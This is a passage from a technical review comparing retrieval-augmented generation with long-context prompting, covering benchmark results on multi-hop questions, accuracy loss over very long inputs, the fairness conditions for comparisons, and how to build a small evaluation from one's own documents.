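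GrepSeek's gains over Search-R1 were mostly on multi-hop questions, where exact names help to follow a chain of facts. It scored 62.3 on HotpotQA and 51.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with Search-R1's best scores of 56.6 and 43.0. It gained 1.5 points on Natural Questions, was level on TriviaQA, and lost 2.4 points on PopQA. An accent in a name can prevent an exact match, and grep returns matches in file order, so a better passage may appear too late in the results to be read.

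GrepSeek used 2.3 to 2.7 commands per question on the one-hop benchmarks and 2.8 to 3.8 on the Wikipedia-based multi-hop ones. The agent often made more than one attempt even when a single passage could answer the question.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long conversations. It tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to the search tools. Grep did better in all ten when the harness put results straight into the prompt, but in only five when the harness saved them to a file for the model to open.

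The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers' harness also began every question with 15 results from embedding search, so its grep condition used both methods. A second experiment that included the same full collection gave very different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code reached 94.0%, and embedding search beat grep in the researchers' harness. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general. Answers about conversations often repeat exact names and dates, which suit grep.

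Text matching can also help without repeated search. *Beyond Top-K* tested an agent that matches text and reads chosen line ranges on 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report, most of it tables. The agent answered 58.8% correctly, compared with 35.3% for a carefully tuned embedding search. The same agent loop with an embedding tool answered 27.5% correctly, so searching repeatedly was not enough. Plain BM25 showed no statistically significant difference from the text-matching agent, which suggests that matching exact words and numbers mattered more than how many searches were run.

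### Losing accuracy in long searches

MuSiQue questions need at most four facts, but some research questions need dozens of searches, and the agent's prompt grows with each search. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on three benchmarks of such research questions. The models had context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

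Accuracy dropped sharply as searches got longer. The models often stopped well before the window was full, either giving up or offering a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, ended 58.2% of its searches on BrowseComp, the hardest benchmark, in one of these ways.

Harder questions take longer searches, so the drop doesn't by itself show that length is harmful. Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and found that the models also stopped early on questions they usually answered correctly. Early stopping was more common when the prompt held more failed attempts, even among searches of similar length.

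Telling GLM-4.7 to continue hardly helped, lowering its rate of early stopping on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. Removing old material from the prompt worked better. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, keeping only the search results from the last three turns raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%. Tool calls rose from 15.5 to 28.2 per question, so some of the gain came from searching longer.

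Another approach gives parts of the search to sub-agents, which work in separate prompts and return only a summary. This raised a large Qwen model's average accuracy on the three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result for that model. GLM-4.7 rose from 51.8% to 57.5% with sub-agents, but scored 60.4% when it summarised its own earlier searches once the prompt reached a set length.

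## How well current models use very long inputs

Long-context prompting works only as well as the model can read the entire prompt. Accuracy often falls well before the input reaches the advertised context limit, so a designer who wants to drop the retriever should first check how much of the window the chosen model can use.

### The weak middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models 10, 20 or 30 documents per question from Natural Questions, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and with 20 or 30 documents its worst score was below its accuracy with no documents. Versions of the same models with longer context windows did no better.

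A second task replaced language with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair it needed was in the middle of the prompt. Putting the question both before and after the text almost solved this task but hardly changed the results with documents.

At least two strong current models no longer seem to miss information in the middle of long inputs, though the evidence is indirect. Banerjee and colleagues planted one sentence halfway through book text of up to a million characters and a second one elsewhere, and asked models to cite the lines they used. Gemini 3 Flash cited the middle sentence 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%.

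GPT-4o cited the first sentence 71.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited it 64.6% of the time. These misses don't seem to follow the older pattern of overlooking material in the middle of the input, because both models cited the second sentence only about 21% of the time, even though it was at the very start or end in half the placements. However, the second sentence stated a fact a model may already know, such as that brandade is a fish dish, so the two sentences' citation rates aren't directly comparable. A proper retest would put the same sentence at different positions in the same text.

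### What the tests measure

Most long-context tests use one of four designs.

| Design | Typical task | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| One planted sentence | Find an out-of-place sentence in a book | The model can find text that stands out |
| Several planted facts | Combine two facts, or pick one of eight similar items | It can find every item and tell them apart |
| No shared words | Match a question to evidence worded differently | It can recognise evidence by its meaning |
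| Aggregation | Count or compare facts from the whole text | It can use most of the text at once |

NoLiMa, the best-known test of the third kind, hides a sentence about a vegan character in book text. The harder question is who can't eat brandade, and the easier one is who can't eat fish-based meals. Neither question shares a distinctive word with the sentence. When Banerjee and colleagues planted only that sentence, they put it at the start, a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, or at the end.

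In aggregation tests, almost any line may affect the answer. In OOLong, the model must count and compare facts scattered through the text. In GraphWalks, it receives a graph as a long list of connections and must find, for example, which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point. A long prompt can help most on these questions, because a retriever that returns the top k passages leaves out most of the text.

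### Twenty-six models, from 8,000 to a million tokens

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths, each double the one before. For each skill they averaged the scores s over the lengths ℓ as the area under the curve:

score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Because the lengths double at each step, the step from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up half of the total, and everything above 128,000 makes up 88%. The table shows average scores for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and up to a million. The basic skills tests are an eight-item planted-fact test, OOLong and GraphWalks. The applied tasks cover question answering, learning from examples, code and memory of long conversations.

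| | Basic, to 128,000 | Basic, to 1 million | Applied, to 128,000 | Applied, to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.9 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 69.5 | 45.0 |

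Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 held up best on the basic skills, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the applied tasks. The overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash fell by only 5 to 15 points as inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. These drops somewhat understate the loss, because a third of the overall score comes from tests whose length doesn't change.

Other models' scores dropped abruptly just past 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4 at 256,000. When a prompt was longer than a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some models never received all the evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that drops beyond 128,000 tokens combine the effects of weak reading and this truncation. Either problem makes a model less useful to someone who needs a million tokens.

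The question-answering task is the closest to a retriever's job because the model has to name the passages that hold the evidence. It normally gets credit only if it names all of them. Scores on this task and the planted-fact test fell the most as inputs got longer. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 on the question-answering task with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 30.5 with inputs of up to a million, which by the formula means an average of about 25 beyond 128,000. It scored 98 on learning from examples with prompts of up to a million tokens.

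Models that reason at length before answering lost less of their score overall. Eleven of the 15 lost under 25%, while models that don't reason at length lost about 20% to 60%. Newer and stronger models are also more likely to reason, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Questions about generated documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents. Every question therefore has a known answer that no model can have memorised. Some questions need one document, some need several, and others are traps that ask about things that appear nowhere in the documents or about details that a document leaves out.

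When inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss in accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. One very small model improved, but it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly at either length.

Only 11 models could take 200,000 tokens, and their results at 128,000 were a poor guide to what happened next:

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
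|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers to 72% of the trap questions, up from 7% at 32,000.

Accuracy fell most on questions that needed several documents. On these, the largest Qwen3 Coder model dropped from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000, compared with a drop from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions.

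Roig tested only open-weight models, several of them from 2024, so the median isn't an estimate for the leading commercial models.

### Eight near misses among 26,000 words

Strong models can also fail at 128,000 tokens if the text contains near misses. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each with five consecutive strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, either scattered through the list or grouped around the target. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each model set to reason at length.

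| | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys grouped with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 |

Scattering the decoys did not make them harder to reject, but the model had to search the whole list for them, whereas a group of nearly sorted runs probably stands out as a region worth checking.

The drop to 1% also depends on a limit of 16,000 output tokens, which included the model's reasoning. Reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. When Jain and Velingker raised it to 128,000, GPT-5.4's accuracy without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. Its scores on the harder versions also rose but stayed lower. Decoys had a much weaker effect when the words were taken in order from real documents. There, scattered decoys lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 12 points and did not lower GPT-5.4's.

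Sorting random strings is very different from answering questions. The closest real case is a collection with many near-copies, such as yearly versions of the same contract that differ in one clause.

### Why GPT-5 scored 98% on an easier test

Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts at random positions among unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length up to a million characters. Each score comes from 100 trials, so 98% is compatible with a true rate of about 93%.

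This result doesn't show that models can use a million-token window well. A million characters of this text is only about 200,000 tokens, and the researchers had made sure that the surrounding facts couldn't be confused with the planted ones, which they say is why the test left so little room for errors. When they gave GPT-5 all the news articles a question needed mixed with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total, it answered 86% of 50 questions correctly. Those questions were also harder in other ways, so length and distractors may not explain the whole difference.

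### The newest models

None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a one-million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2, but this is the maximum input length and doesn't measure how well the model uses long inputs. When Anthropic announced the model in November 2026, it mentioned improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

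According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 reached an F1 of 91.1 on GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores measure more than the effect of length, because a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger graph, which makes the problem harder. The models in *GraphNIAH*, where the extra length was only filler, showed no significant loss.

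Leading models have clearly improved on very long inputs, but a team can't use a graph score to predict how well a model will answer questions about the team's contracts or manuals.

### Why finding a planted sentence isn't enough

A perfect score on a planted-sentence test shows that a model can find a single clear fact at that length. It doesn't show that retrieval can be dropped, partly because retrieval also does well on this test. Search ranks a sentence first when it is unlike everything around it, so the test can't separate the two approaches.

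Skill at finding planted facts also transfers badly. In the results of Huang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first of the 26 models on the planted-fact test up to 128,000 tokens but 18th at naming the passages needed to answer a question. The planted-fact test didn't predict the second ranking even though it used eight similar items, which made it harder than finding a single planted sentence.

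Tests that plant a sentence in a long input also always contain the answer. Users sometimes ask about things their documents don't cover, and a model should then say so. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of Roig's single-document questions correctly, but it invented answers to 53% of the trap questions, which the document doesn't answer.

### Building a small test from one's own documents

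Testing a system on the documents and questions it will handle is more informative than any of these benchmarks, and 100 questions are enough to reveal large problems.

1. Write the questions from the documents and record which passages each one needs. Include questions that need one passage, several passages and the whole collection, plus about 20 that the documents don't answer. Word them differently from the text.
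2. Change some names and figures in the documents, so that the model can't answer from memory. Make each change everywhere the fact appears, or the text will contradict itself.
3. Ask every question with only the needed passages in the prompt. This gives the model's best score, and errors here have nothing to do with length.
4. Ask the same questions at several lengths, up to the full length planned. Fill the prompt with other documents from the same collection, since unrelated text is too easy to ignore. Measure length in the model's own tokens.
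5. Spread the needed passages over the start, middle and end of the prompt, and compare the scores by position.
6. Number the lines and ask the model to cite the ones it used. On NoLiMa, this also raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points at 300,000 to 900,000 characters.
7. Allow plenty of output tokens, and count refusals, cut-off answers and invented answers separately from other errors.

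For whole-collection questions, step 3 needs a short summary table of the relevant facts in place of the passages.

Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 questions right with only the needed passages and 85 with the full prompt, because 13 answers became wrong and 3 became right. The standard error of the difference is about √16 / 100, or 4 points, so the true loss is probably between 2 and 18 points. That is enough to show that the longer prompt lowers accuracy, but 100 questions are too few to choose between two models that differ by three points.

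Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, running 100 questions with a million tokens each costs about $800, before any discount for text the prompts share. It makes sense to test shorter inputs first and stop if accuracy has already dropped too far.

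## Whole collection in the window versus retrieval: direct comparisons

A model that loses accuracy on very long prompts may still do better with the whole collection than with retrieved passages, because retrieval loses accuracy too. The only way to find out is to run both methods on the same questions. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2023, with conflicting results, mostly because their tests were set up differently.

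### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison meets five conditions:

1. Both methods work from the same collection. The long prompt contains everything the retriever searches. The experimenter doesn't cut it short or build it around the gold passages, which the retriever has to find for itself.
2. The experimenter tunes the retrieval, trying several retrievers, chunk sizes and passage orders and choosing among them on questions outside the final test.
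3. Retrieval gets several token budgets, from a few passages up to the point where accuracy stops rising.
4. The model can't answer the questions from memory. Questions it already knows hide the difference between the methods.
5. There are enough questions to tell a real gap from chance.

How many questions are enough depends on how often the two methods disagree. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 13,628 questions with the whole text and again with retrieved text. On 26% of them, exactly one of the two answers was right. At that rate, the standard error of the gap over n questions is about √(0.26 / n), which gives these intervals:

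| Questions | 95% interval around the measured gap |
|---|---|
| 38 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,100 | ±3 points |

Several of the best-known comparisons used 100 to 350 questions per dataset, too few to detect a gap of five points reliably.

### Stronger readers gain more from the whole text

*Retrieval Meets Long Context Large Language Models* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first comparisons. The researchers extended the context window of Meta's open model Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to as many as 32,000 and tested it on seven datasets. Without retrieval, the model read the document, truncated if it didn't fit the window. With retrieval, it read the five 300-word chunks that best matched the question. The table shows the average score out of 100 across the seven datasets.

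| Model and window | Document | Retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 4,000 tokens | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, 16,000 tokens | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, 32,000 tokens | 37.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, 32,000 tokens | 28.2 | 27.6 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that retrieval helps large models even when their windows are long, but their averages combine opposite results. With the 32,000-token window, retrieval added 7.7 points on MuSiQue and 4.4 on HotpotQA, where most of the supplied Wikipedia paragraphs are irrelevant. It lowered the score by 4.3 points on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about single stories and articles. The typical MuSiQue or HotpotQA collection fit in the window, so the long prompt probably scored lower on those datasets because the model used it poorly. Xu and colleagues also found that Llama 2 70B tended to miss evidence in the middle of its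 prompt.

A year later, the result had reversed for the strongest models. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, compared using the whole text with using the five best 300-word chunks on nine datasets. Using the whole text scored higher by an average of 12.4 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.1 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with retrieval on the two datasets with the longest texts, which were far too long for its 16,000-token window.

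*LongBench v2* (2024) reports a similar split between models on 503 difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 0.6 points higher with the long prompt than with its best retrieval setting. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text than with its whole 128,000-token window, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus also did better with retrieval. Memory played little part, since five models given no text scored between 26% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But with 503 questions, a 4.1-point gap is just within the range expected from chance. Some of the long prompts were also incomplete. According to *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), the benchmark's code repositories average 167,000 tokens, more than these windows could hold.

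The clearest evidence on reader strength comes from novels. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, drawing on plot summaries from Wikipedia and a Chinese equivalent. They checked the answers by web search and discarded any question that any of four leading models could answer from memory. No model scored above 11.7% on the remaining 1,124 questions without the book.

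The study compared three methods. The first gave the model the entire novel. The second gave it the three best 512-token chunks from a single search. The third let an agent search up to eight times, receiving three chunks each time. The table shows accuracy in percent for the models with million-token windows.

| | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
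| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

With the whole novel in the window, every model in the table except GPT-4.1 mini scored above 64.8%, the best search score among the 12 models tested, which came from Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.1 mini has the same window as GPT-4.1 but gained nothing from the full text. The lead of the whole novel over repeated search ranges from −0.5 to +19 points across models. A poor retriever is unlikely to explain this variation, because all the models used the same retriever and chunks.

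The limit on retrieved text may explain much of the lead's size, however. Eight searches return at most 24 chunks, or about 12,000 tokens, and in other tests on novels, accuracy kept rising with more retrieved text.

### Small retrieval budgets exaggerate the gap

Three research groups have used En.MC, the part of the ∞Bench benchmark that has about 230 multiple-choice questions on novels averaging 184,000 tokens. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024), in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*, used it to challenge the Google DeepMind result. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu used it in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* to compare simple and complex retrieval.

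| Study | Reader | Text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* | GPT-4o | Five chunks of 300 words | 41.1% |
| | GPT-4o | Novel, cut to fit | 76.4% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Five chunks of 300 words | 51.1% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole novel | 85.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Novel, cut to fit | 71.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 24,000 retrieved tokens | 88.7% |
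| Laitenberger and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,500 retrieved tokens | 75.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 10,000 retrieved tokens | 90.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 30,000 retrieved tokens | 93.1% |

GPT-4o scored 41% with about 2,000 tokens of retrieved text in the Google DeepMind study and 76% with 1,500 tokens in the test by Laitenberger and colleagues. The two groups used versions of GPT-4o released six months apart, different embedding models and different chunk sizes. The later study's prompt also asked for a short explanation before the answer. These differences changed the score by 35 points, as much as the long prompt's lead over retrieval in the earlier study.

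The table doesn't prove that retrieval is better, either. A typical novel from this set doesn't fit in the context window of GPT-4o or Llama, so their long prompts were missing part of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro could fit the whole novel, and it scored 7.5 points lower than GPT-4o with 30,000 retrieved tokens. But that gap is between different models, and it is barely larger than chance could produce with 230 questions. Retrieval also had an advantage because its token budget was the best of several tried on the test questions.

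In the Google DeepMind study, retrieval caught up as the researchers raised the number of chunks, and beyond 50 chunks it did about as well as the whole text on average. Part of that convergence is trivial, because seven of the nine datasets come from a benchmark whose texts average 7,000 words, and 50 chunks of 300 words add up to 15,000.

Yu and colleagues, like Laitenberger and colleagues, put the retrieved chunks back in the order of the original text. On En.QA, the open-ended counterpart of En.MC, this made little difference with eight chunks, but with 128 it raised F1 from 38.4 to 44.4. Accuracy still fell if they retrieved too much. It peaked at 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and at 32,000 to 48,000 for the 70B version.

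A simple, well-tuned retrieval system can beat more complicated ones. Laitenberger and colleagues compared retrieval in document order with two multi-stage methods. RAPTOR groups related chunks, has a language model summarise each group, summarises the summaries, and then searches all the levels. ReadAgent compresses a document into short notes and lets the model choose which pages to reread. Retrieval in document order beat both on En.MC, where RAPTOR scored 85.0% with 30,000 tokens per question and ReadAgent scored 90.3% with 86,000.

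This casts some doubt on the comparison by Li and colleagues, who chose RAPTOR as their retrieval method. In their preliminary test, RAPTOR answered 38.5% of questions correctly, while three retrievers that returned plain chunks answered 20% to 22%. Laitenberger and colleagues found the reverse when they gave every method the same number of tokens. On En.MC, even plain chunks in best-first order beat RAPTOR at every token budget. A better retrieval set-up might have narrowed the gap that Li and colleagues measured.

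### How the size of the collection matters

When the collection is small, the two methods give the model nearly the same text. QuALITY's documents have 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Laitenberger and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 91.2% of its questions correctly with the whole document and 90.4% with up to 8,000 retrieved tokens. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 81.0% and 81.2%. The scores differed noticeably only when retrieval had to leave out part of the document. With 2,000 retrieved tokens, about a third of the average document, GPT-4o scored 86.4%.

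Lee and colleagues tested larger collections with their LOFT benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro read either the entire collection or the 40 documents that the Gecko retriever ranked highest. With collections of up to 128,000 tokens, the two methods performed about equally, averaging 53% and 52% over six datasets. At a million tokens, accuracy dropped when the model read the entire collection.

Newer models may handle long inputs better. In *SagaScale*, accuracy with long prompts was 6.3 points lower across all the novels than on those under 128,000 tokens. The drop was 6.8 points with a single search and 5.5 with repeated searches, so retrieval had no clear advantage on longer books. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well at every length, while the other models with million-token windows did worse on longer books.

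If the collection doesn't fit in the window, experimenters have to choose what goes into the long prompt, and that choice can determine the result. The 609 news articles of MultiHop-RAG come to about 1.2 million tokens, so Banerjee and colleagues built a prompt for each question from the articles that contained the evidence and 20 others, and let retrieval search all 609. With ten chunks and instructions to cite evidence, retrieval scored 26 to 34 points below the long prompt for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

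Banerjee and colleagues say this doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms, because no user could build such a prompt without already knowing which articles contain the answer. Most of the gap comes from having to find those articles. The prompts also differed in length, at about 58,000 tokens versus 2,600. When retrieval returned 200 chunks (about 51,000 tokens) and the models didn't have to cite evidence, the gap shrank to between zero and ten points, which could be due to chance with 50 questions.

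### How the kind of question matters

The results don't closely fit a pattern in which retrieval matches the long prompt on one-hop questions and loses on multi-hop ones, where it has to find every passage. The next table shows accuracy from LOFT at 128,000 tokens, measured by containment.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Whole collection | 40 retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One-hop | 84% | 71% |
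| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 75% | 70% |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 55% | 45% |
| TopiOCQA | Conversation | 34% | 35% |
| QAMPARI | Many answers | 44% | 55% |
| QUEST | Many answers | 28% | 35% |

The long prompt's biggest lead was on the one-hop set. Lee and colleagues attribute its lead on the multi-hop sets to the model's ability to reason step by step over the whole collection, which their retrieval system lacked. The long prompt also included worked examples, and they had used practice questions to choose its wording. Retrieval did better on questions with many answers because Gecko ranks all the passages on a topic highly, so 40 documents can cover most of the answers. Retrieval would probably lose this advantage on a question about most of the collection, since no short list of documents could cover it.

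Each LOFT dataset has at most 100 questions, so only the largest gaps mean much. Li and colleagues used far more questions and removed those GPT-4o could answer from memory. The table gives exact match scores on their larger datasets and on MultiDoc2Dial, a small dialogue dataset.

| Dataset | Questions | Whole text | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 373 | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1,113 | 78.7% | 65.0% |
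| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1,036 | 57.3% | 41.6% |
| MuSiQue | 1,663 | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | 2,725 | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| NarrativeQA (books and films) | 1,880 | 29.7% | 21.5% |
| NovelQA (novels) | 869 | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 2,674 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| MultiDoc2Dial (dialogues) | 158 | 8.9% | 24.1% |

Over all 12 datasets, models scored 56.3% with the whole text and 49.0% with retrieval. Again, the gap on Natural Questions was about as large as on the multi-hop sets. The type of text mattered more. The whole text did better on Wikipedia and stories, the methods tied on research papers, and retrieval did better on dialogues. Li and colleagues suggest that papers and dialogues divide naturally into segments, which makes the right one easier to retrieve.

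They also warn that their Wikipedia results may be unfair to retrieval. The text for each of these questions combines relevant paragraphs with added noise, so it is in effect already a search result, and a second search can only remove useful text or break it up. The texts were also short by current standards, averaging 18,000 tokens for Natural Questions and 5,000 for QuALITY in the original sets.

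The Google DeepMind study looked at why retrieval fails by examining questions that a model called unanswerable from the retrieved chunks. It describes four common causes:

- The search needs the result of an earlier step, as when a question asks the nationality of a song's performer.
- The question is too general to make a good query, such as what a group thinks about some topic.
- The question is too long and complex for the retriever.
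- The answer is only implied. To say what caused the shadow behind a spaceship, a reader may have to connect events that never mention the shadow.

Missing steps caused most failures on the Wikipedia multi-hop sets, and implied answers caused most of those on NarrativeQA. Repeated searches can help with missing steps, but a reader may need the whole story to find an implied answer.

Banerjee and colleagues tested another weakness of retrieval, giving both methods the same collection. Each question in their QASPER-MP test comes with 11 research papers, only one of which is relevant, and identifies that paper by an author's surname or two or three words of its title. Most paragraphs contain neither, so a retriever that compares single paragraphs with the question can't easily tell which paper a paragraph comes from.

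Putting all the papers in the prompt beat the best retrieval variant for all five leading models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 with all the papers and 0.54 with retrieval. But retrieval returned only three paragraphs. There were also only 38 questions, so even a gap of 0.13 could be chance for any one model. The agreement between models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same questions. In a larger run of 200 questions, the long prompt also beat retrieval for three open models, by 0.07 to 0.24.

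Part of this weakness is easy to fix. When Banerjee and colleagues added the paper's title and abstract above each paragraph, retrieval improved for four of the five leading models.

The LaRA benchmark (2025) was designed to compare the two methods. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) says LaRA tests models on finding a precise fact, reasoning, comparing parts of a text, and avoiding hallucination. The texts are novels, financial statements and research papers, with names replaced so that models can't rely on memory. According to *Route Before Retrieve*, LaRA has 887 questions at 32,000 tokens and 1,439 at 128,000, enough to detect gaps of a few points. The LaRA paper concludes in its title that there is "no silver bullet".

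Du, Hu and colleagues criticise LaRA because a language model wrote its questions from isolated chunks, which tends to produce simple questions about one place in the text. Such questions should suit a retriever better than their own questions, which require information from several passages.

### Questions that only retrieval gets right

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, retrieval correctly answered 1,294 questions (9.5%) that the long-prompt system got wrong. One asked where Valancourt, a character in a novel, lost his wealth. The long-prompt system found the sentence saying that he went to Paris and lost his wealth, but answered "In Gambling". Another asked whether a set of tweets came from a specific region. The system answered yes, giving as its reason that they came from 16 countries. In both cases it found the evidence but misread the question.

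Not all of the 9.5% is an advantage of retrieval, since two runs of the same method would probably also disagree on some questions. On the dialogue set, retrieval led by exact match, but when Li and colleagues also counted F1, the long prompt gave the better answer on 65 questions and retrieval on 58.

Some long prompts fail because the model's answer doesn't follow the required format, so the scoring program can't read it. On novels that fit their windows, several models in *SagaScale* scored lower with the full text than with repeated search. The table also shows how often the long-prompt answers had this formatting problem.

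| | Up to eight searches | Whole novel | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.4% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.1% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 63.1% | 53.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 61.4% | 55.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 64.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |

If only readable answers counted, o1 and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4 would score 73% to 75% with the whole novel, well ahead of repeated search. These figures may be too high, since the unreadable answers may have come from harder questions. The same correction raises o4-mini only to 58%, still below its search score, so formatting doesn't fully explain why it did worse with the whole novel.

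The prompt put the format instructions before the novel and only the question after it. Repeating the instructions at the end might recover many of these answers, though Du, Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Position matters in long prompts. When Lee and colleagues moved the question from the end of the LOFT prompt to the beginning, the average score over 11 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

Repeated search can fail because the model answers too soon. Du, Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple probability model in which each step gives a right answer with probability a, a wrong one with probability e, and otherwise leads to another search. With unlimited searches, accuracy is a / (a + e), so if a is 0.3, lowering e from 0.3 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. DeepSeek-R1, which often gave wrong answers, scored 40.3% with repeated search and 48.8% with a single search. A comparison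 between a long prompt and an agent therefore also tests whether the model keeps searching when it should.

### Which results hold up under the fairness conditions

None of the studies that report scores for both methods meets all five conditions.

| | Same collection | Retrieval options tried | Several budgets | Memory ruled out | Questions per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Long texts cut | Three retrievers | Yes | No | 150 to 2,000 |
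| Lee and colleagues | Yes | One retriever | No | Measured on some sets | Up to 100 |
| *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* | Yes for Gemini | Two retrievers | Yes | By instruction only | About 150 to 350 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cut for Llama and GPT-4o | Two orders | Yes | No | 224 and 351 |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, QuALITY | Yes | Four methods | Yes | No | 2,086 |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Six methods | No | Yes | 54 to 2,725 |
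| Du, Hu and colleagues | Yes | One retriever, two methods | No | Yes | 1,124 |
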